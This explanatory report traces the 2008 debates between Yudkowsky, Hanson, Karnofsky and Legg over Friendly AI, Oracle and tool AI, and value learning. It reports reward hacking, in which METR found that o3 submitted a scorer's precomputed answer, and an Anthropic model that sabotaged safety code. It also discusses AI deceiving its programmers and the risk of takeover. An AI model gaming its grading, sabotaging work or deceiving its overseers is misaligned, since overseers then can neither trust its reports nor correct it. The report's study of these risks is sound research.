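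A commenter thought the young machine's motives would be worse than this suggests. The few smiles it could get early on would matter little to it compared with what it could produce later, so it would behave well mainly to deceive its programmers.

### From smiles to happiness

On 30 August, in "Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness", Yudkowsky considered the obvious repair of aiming at happiness itself. He guessed at the reasoning behind proposals like Hibbard's. People know without calculating anything that turning up the burner makes water boil sooner. In the same way, they reason that happy people smile and smiles reinforce the AI, so the AI will make people happy. This kind of reasoning works for boiling water but fails with a superintelligence, which will look for easier ways to make people smile than making them happy.

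Even a machine with a perfect understanding of human happiness would be dangerous if it valued nothing else. Yudkowsky imagined a parent who is proud and a little sad that their daughter has left on a one-way voyage to a distant cluster of galaxies. If the ship is destroyed, a machine that cares only about happiness will never tell the parent, because it gives the truth no weight. Testing the machine first would not reveal most of these problems, because they appear only when it is powerful enough to do things its builders never considered.

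Hanson commented that governments, charities and parents also try to pass on their values, with limited success, and that this should inform expectations about AI. Yudkowsky thought the comparison useless because a programmer chooses every 1 and 0 in a program and might prove theorems about what it will do, which no parent can do with a child. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was planning "a provably friendly God to rule us all", and that other people could reasonably plan for other futures. The leading AI systems of 2026 are closer to Hanson's comparison in that they are neural networks with billions of numbers set by training, not chosen by a programmer, and no one has proved that they will keep any particular values.

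### An AI that only answers questions

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, published on 31 August, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that an Oracle AI, a machine that only answers questions, would need goals, though people who suggest building one often say it wouldn't. A person who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't feel that they are pursuing a goal, but they wanted to answer, and they had a watch and the skill to read it. An Oracle would have to decide what to think about, what information to gather and how to improve its own program. Good answers are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, and only a powerful optimization process would find them. He worried about what else such a process might do.

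The next suggestion is usually to forbid side effects by giving the Oracle an infinite penalty for affecting the world except through its answers. But computing is a physical process. A spinning hard drive exerts a slight gravitational pull on everything around it, and in a chaotic system like the weather a tiny disturbance can grow into a large one. Every option therefore carries the infinite penalty, and the machine has no basis for choosing between them. Yudkowsky admitted that he had picked a silly version of the proposal, though he had heard people make it. A more careful builder would penalise only large or important effects, but would then have to define "important", which again depends on human values. He also thought that sealing the machine off would not be enough, since people would still read its answers and it might manipulate them.

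Some people hoped to ask an Oracle for the code of an AI that always does the right thing. To answer as the questioner intends, the Oracle must already know what "the right thing" means. On Yudkowsky's theory, that meaning is an enormous computation nobody has written down, so whoever built such an Oracle would already have done the hard part of building a Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky wrote that someone could build an Oracle, but that getting it to answer questions "the way the programmers meant them" was itself a large problem in Friendly AI. In the comments he added that every year or so he reconsidered how much safety an Oracle would provide, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought the idea might be important.

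### Karnofsky's tool

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought Yudkowsky had overlooked a simpler possibility. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised the organisation where Yudkowsky worked, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A reader reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

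Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to decide whether to take it. He described two kinds of program, agents and tools, that both start by calculating the action that would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Nothing in the tool's instructions rewards it for getting the user to agree, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception. He thought almost all software could work this way, and that a powerful tool might help so much with designing safe agents that the earlier theory of Friendly AI would be unnecessary. He found the passage about Oracles needing goals too vague to count against any of this.

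Yudkowsky (2012) argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that the simple description of a tool AI leaves out most of the difficulty. No program can check every possible plan for curing a disease, so the tool has to invent promising ones, and how it searches determines which ones it finds. It also has to work out what the user wants, predict the results and explain them. If it recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein will fold as predicted. Requiring explanations that people find convincing gives the tool a reason to influence what they believe.

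He borrowed an example from a reader. Someone asks a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it accurately reports that the disease will soon kill them. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky also denied that software normally waits for approval. Cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs buy shares without anyone's approval. He accepted that a planning tool might be the best design, but he thought judging this would take the same skills as building a Friendly agent. Karnofsky's separation of planning from acting removes one danger, since a plan on a screen does nothing until someone uses it. This separation protects people less as they lose the ability to judge the plans.

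### What language models have shown

Companies first train language models to predict text written by people, then adjust them using human ratings or automatic scores. A model with only the first kind of training can answer many questions without any sign of a plan to change the world. This counts in favour of Karnofsky's position and against the idea that useful answers require dangerous goals. But developers soon turned the models into more than tools by letting them run programs, browse the web and work for hours on their own, because people found that more useful. A commenter on Karnofsky's objection had predicted in 2012 that people would move in that direction for the sake of speed and capability.

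In 2023 two critics argued that language models had also undermined *Magical Categories*. Quintin Pope (2023) wrote *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* in response to a podcast on which Yudkowsky claimed that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope objected, among other things, that trained networks learn human concepts well.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued more narrowly that it had once seemed very hard to specify a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones roughly as people do. By 2023 anyone could describe an outcome to the language model GPT-4 and ask whether it was good, and its answers were close to an ordinary person's. Barnett didn't accuse MIRI of predicting that AIs would misunderstand human values.

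Yudkowsky's defenders replied that for years they had expected a clever AI to know what people care about, and that the hard part was making it care too. Parts of *Magical Categories* support each side. The example of permanent smiles fits the defenders' reading. But Yudkowsky also wrote there that the real problem was communicating the boundaries of words like "good", which no training data could fully settle. Barnett can fairly say that communicating them has turned out easier than the post suggested, at least for familiar cases.

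Unfamiliar cases are harder to judge. Asking a model about outcomes a person has thought of is a mild test, because a superintelligence would search for whatever the function rates highest. Researchers have run such searches on image classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs, and found meaningless patterns that the classifiers label as familiar objects with near certainty. Molecular smileys would be the same sort of error.

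In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett granted that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but he found it more plausible that its training had generalised in the natural way, as it might in a person. He added that this does not show that machines smarter than people will be easy to align. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) later complained that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares relied on parables and vague theory in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where readers would expect evidence.

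Experiments on cheating now supply some evidence. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 tried to cheat in 39 of 128 runs, or about 30%, on a set of difficult, automatically scored AI research tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a faster program but instead found and submitted the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user had intended such behaviour, and it answered no every time. In a broader set of software tasks, o3 cheated in fewer than 1% of runs. METR suggested that o3 cheated more in the research tasks partly because it could read their scoring code.

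METR could not see how o3 had learned to do this. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the learning directly in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating earned full marks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. In another version, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the 12% is weak evidence of how often models in public use would do this.

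In both experiments, the models had learned what people wanted. That supports Hibbard and Barnett's view that machines can learn human concepts, and Yudkowsky's view that learning them is not enough. But the models were not single-minded maximizers, since o3 did not cheat in most runs, and changing the instructions changed what Anthropic's model learned from its rewards.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, is much more worried. He said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, November 2026). He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The experiments support his account of the training problem, but they cannot show whether or when it will lead to a takeover.

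## Yudkowsky's account of his own mistakes about AI

In 1997 Yudkowsky believed that any superintelligence would do what was right without being taught to, and he wanted to build one as soon as possible. He spent August 2008 arguing against that belief. In twelve posts, which Less Wrong now collects as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, he explained how he came to hold it and what changed his mind. The last two, "Beyond the Reach of God" and "My Bayesian Enlightenment", appeared on 4 and 5 October 2008, just after the period this report covers.

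### The case for building a superintelligence at once

*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* gives the argument that had convinced him. It starts by asking whether life has any meaning, which for him amounted to asking whether anything is really right. He didn't know, but he thought he could decide what to do anyway:

1. If some things really are right, a superintelligence will find out what they are, better than people can, and will act accordingly.
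2. If nothing is right, no outcome is better than any other, so building a superintelligence loses nothing.
3. Either way there is no reason to hold back, so people should build one as fast as they can.

Let *p* be the chance that some things really are right, and *G* the gain from building the machine if they are. The expected gain is *pG* + (1 − *p*) × 0, which is positive however small *p* is. Yudkowsky's ignorance about morality therefore made no difference to the decision to build it.

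The mistake is counting the loss as zero if nothing matters. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky traced it to an assumption he had never examined, that "right" means whatever an argument could persuade every possible mind to do. If no such argument exists, nothing seems to matter. But people who want to stay alive lose just as much when a machine kills them, whether or not an argument could have stopped it. If that loss is *L*, the expected gain becomes *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, and when *G* and *L* are equal, building the machine makes sense only if *p* is above one half.

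The first premise also has a gap. A machine could discover what is right and not want to do it, just as a human can recognise a correct heap of pebbles and feel no urge to build one. A reader who had once shared Yudkowsky's view added the practical objection that nobody can program a search for moral truth without specifying what would count as finding it, so the programmer has to make the choice the machine was supposed to make.

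Yudkowsky told another reader that he had thought of rightness as a plain but indescribable property of actions, much as some philosophers think of the redness of red. He had assumed that no human could explain it, so he didn't try.

Yudkowsky was also in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology, which would let people build machines atom by atom, to arrive soon. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes an essay that Yudkowsky last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty, which predicts that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. Yudkowsky thought people were virtually certain to misuse it and might destroy the planet, so he wanted superintelligence to arrive first.

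### A doubt, and a patch

In 2000 it occurred to Yudkowsky that some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. His answer was that in a meaningless world it would not be right to respect their wishes either. But he saw that those people would still have a motive to oppose his project and support a different one. He had believed that nobody could have a legitimate conflict of interest over superintelligence, but these people did. The conflict applied even to Brian Atkins, who was paying for Yudkowsky's institute and would presumably prefer to live. Yudkowsky didn't want Atkins to fund something he would object to if he understood it.

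So he began working out how to give an AI a fallback morality, in case it found none for itself. He regarded this as a small repair to a sound plan. In hindsight he thought his reasons mattered far less than the fact that he was now trying to specify a morality in terms a programmer could use, and could no longer rely on a mysterious rightness to fill the gaps.

*Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes how little Yudkowsky's plans changed at first. Until 2000 he wanted a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project that would try evolutionary programming, ad hoc rules and anything else that might produce a superintelligence. By 2001 he had dropped his idea of an open-source project of this kind, and he called Friendly AI a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life was meaningless. He still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had the money, and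 still wanted researchers to share everything they found.

The contingency plan made it easier for him to doubt his theory, because he could now be wrong without the world ending. He could allow a 10% chance that he had been mistaken, and later 20%. But he thought that conceding so gradually had slowed him down. After each small concession he could find a new justification for the old strategy, whereas one large admission would have forced him to ask which of his plans depended on the belief he was giving up. His plans had all assumed that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous.

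### The end of the plan

According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, the idea of an optimization process ended it. Yudkowsky reached that idea through an unfinished science fiction story. In 2002 he had written a book chapter contrasting human intelligence with natural selection, which builds complicated things without foresight. Emil Gilliam, who read the draft, asked whether Yudkowsky's AI design stayed too close to the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that engineers could not understand a completely alien mind well enough to build one.

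The plot of his story involved a physical effect that forced a particular outcome and whatever earlier events were needed to bring it about. The effect did not think or evolve, but comparing it with people and natural selection let him see that all three, in different ways, confine the future to a narrow range of possibilities.

This changed how he thought about an AI's goals. People imagine that a mind might wonder whether its goal is wise, or realise that its makers meant something else, but nobody imagines this about a physical effect. He now pictured an AI as a model linking actions to outcomes and a utility function scoring those outcomes, and he saw that the utility function could be anything. Until then he hadn't been sure that a superintelligence could turn everything into paperclips.

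He then reexamined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing. As far as the design made sense, it would have filled the universe with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. This is plausible, because the machine would have been preparing for a purpose it never discovered.

A commenter called Roko thought Yudkowsky had become too attached to his new idea. Roko saw no evidence that minds which modify themselves turn into utility maximizers, and didn't think engineers should build one just because the mathematics is simple. He gave the example of a program that forever switches a toy world between two states, A and B. No scoring of A and B explains this behaviour. Another commenter suggested giving a high score to the alternation itself, but Roko answered that if whole histories can have scores,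 every possible program maximizes something and the description is empty. Hanson had made much the same complaint about the rock that prefers to lie still. Yudkowsky agreed that human beings are not utility maximizers, but he stood by his idea. It is enough to refute his 1997 plan, which depended on every superintelligence being good, though it does not show that the machines people actually build will be single-minded.

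### "I'm not ready"

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated this realisation to late 2002. He decided he had to stop and say that he didn't know how to build a safe AI and was not ready to write code. This was hard to say in a field that respected people who had programs or start-ups, or at least plans to begin once they had funding.

Yudkowsky had known for some time that an AI project could fail, but he had not really believed that the failure could kill everyone. He had compared himself with rival projects and thought it enough to be more careful than they were. He now thought the comparison irrelevant, because an AI that is safer than its competitors can still be fatal. He concluded that he should not proceed until he positively knew it was safe, however good the arguments for going ahead.

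One commenter mocked this by comparing it to planning to write the Great American Novel by thinking about it for a lifetime. Nick Tarleton replied that such caution would be sensible for a novelist too if a bad enough book could end the world. Others asked how Yudkowsky would ever know that it was safe to proceed, and who would be qualified to check his work.

Shane Legg had a more practical objection. He thought anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on finishing it first would lose the race and have little effect on the future. Most AI researchers he talked to thought worrying about safety was nuts. He would rather the first powerful machine came from people who had at least considered the problem, even if it would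 still probably kill everyone.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a very careful group's design is 95% likely to be safe, but the group has a 1% chance of finishing first, and no rival's machine is safe. Humanity's chance of a safe outcome is then just under 1%. If a hastier group took its place, with a design 10% likely to be safe and a 20% chance of finishing first, that chance would be 2%.

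Vladimir Nesov denied that hasty precautions could give anything like a 10% chance of success. Suppose that safety requires a 150-bit key and researchers have found 100 bits. If they find ten more at the last minute, 40 are still missing, and a guess will be right about once in a trillion tries. He accepted that a plan known to have a 1% chance of success would be worth using if disaster were otherwise nearly certain. But he thought people could know a plan's chances only if they understood the problem well, and in that case they could probably do much better. He also accepted that thinking about AI designs might teach researchers something about safety, provided they didn't try to build them.

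Legg and Nesov's underlying disagreement was about whether partial work on safety brings partial success. It seems to for present systems, since methods everyone agrees are imperfect produce models that behave acceptably most of the time. But Nesov was talking about a machine too powerful for anyone to correct, and good behaviour in weaker systems is limited evidence of how such a machine would behave.

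Yudkowsky told Legg that "Do the right thing" could not be a module added to an AI, because it would have to shape the whole design. He was more hopeful about rivals. He thought there was a limit to how clever people could be and still rush ahead, so anyone able to build a superintelligence would probably see the danger and slow down. He called this the last thread on which humanity's fate hung. A later commenter doubted it, because intelligent people can be willing to risk other people's lives, or work for institutions that push them to.

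### Legg's choice and what followed

In 2010 Legg co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it four years later. His forecast about the race has held up well. Large companies built the powerful AI systems of the 2020s while Friendliness was still unsolved, and Yudkowsky's institute built none of them. In January 2024 the institute announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Legg was also right that researchers would learn things from concrete systems that they could not have learned without them, as they did in the experiments on cheating models.

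But Legg's forecast doesn't show that joining the race made anyone safer. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, and they call for an international halt. A halt would hold everyone to the rule that Yudkowsky adopted for himself in 2002. It would also depend on governments, and in 2008 he still thought his younger self had been largely right that they would do nothing sensible about Friendly AI.

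### What the confession proves

The posts show that an intelligent person who worked hard at reasoning well could stick to a disastrous plan for six years, but not that the view he adopted afterwards is correct. One reader noticed that Yudkowsky wrote about his younger self as "Eliezer1997", almost as if he were someone else, and warned that this could make him overconfident about his present beliefs. Another asked how much his failures had lowered his confidence. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can sound certain or doubtful, and that people should look at what he did. He had demanded much more of an idea before relying on it, had written no AI code, and was preparing in case someone else had to take over his work.

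Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, was not satisfied with that. He wrote in June 2022, after Yudkowsky had begun saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage, and argued that Yudkowsky's estimate deserved no more weight than that of any other clever person who had studied the subject for a long time. He gave several examples of overconfidence, including these:

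| When | What Yudkowsky expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology by 2010, with extinction as the default result | It did not arrive |
| 2001 | His own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | The team built no such AI |
| 2008 | A small team with a few deep insights and little computing power could set off an intelligence explosion | Progress has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data |

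The last example is less clear-cut than the other two, since nobody has yet seen an intelligence explosion. Garfinkel also acknowledged that he had picked unfavourable cases and that a full survey would look better.

Yudkowsky had already disowned the early work that Garfinkel criticized. He told readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as if it came from a different person with the same name. Garfinkel acknowledged this but thought it didn't answer his criticism. He is right that the 2008 posts explain why Yudkowsky took so long to see that AI was dangerous, but not why he expected to build an AI within a decade or why he had been so sure about nanotechnology. Garfinkel's 2008 example also comes from a debate that began weeks after those posts ended.

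Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that people who think about a subject early should be expected to have mixed records. He argued that most people who avoided such mistakes had made no large claims, while many of those who studied the field later had moved towards Yudkowsky's position. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought readers should correct for that and still take his general picture of the problem seriously. Garfinkel answered that being an original thinker does not make someone's probabilities reliable. Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, showed why the probabilities matter. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, work to prevent extinction by a pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000, compared with more than half of cases if the chance is below 50%.

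Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly weighed Yudkowsky's failures against Yudkowsky's early insights and long study of the subject. Garfinkel's examples are still a good reason not to adopt Yudkowsky's near-certainty. They are much weaker evidence against the argument that a superintelligence need not share human values, because anyone can examine that argument without relying on Yudkowsky's record. Yudkowsky also accepted it only after years of believing the opposite.
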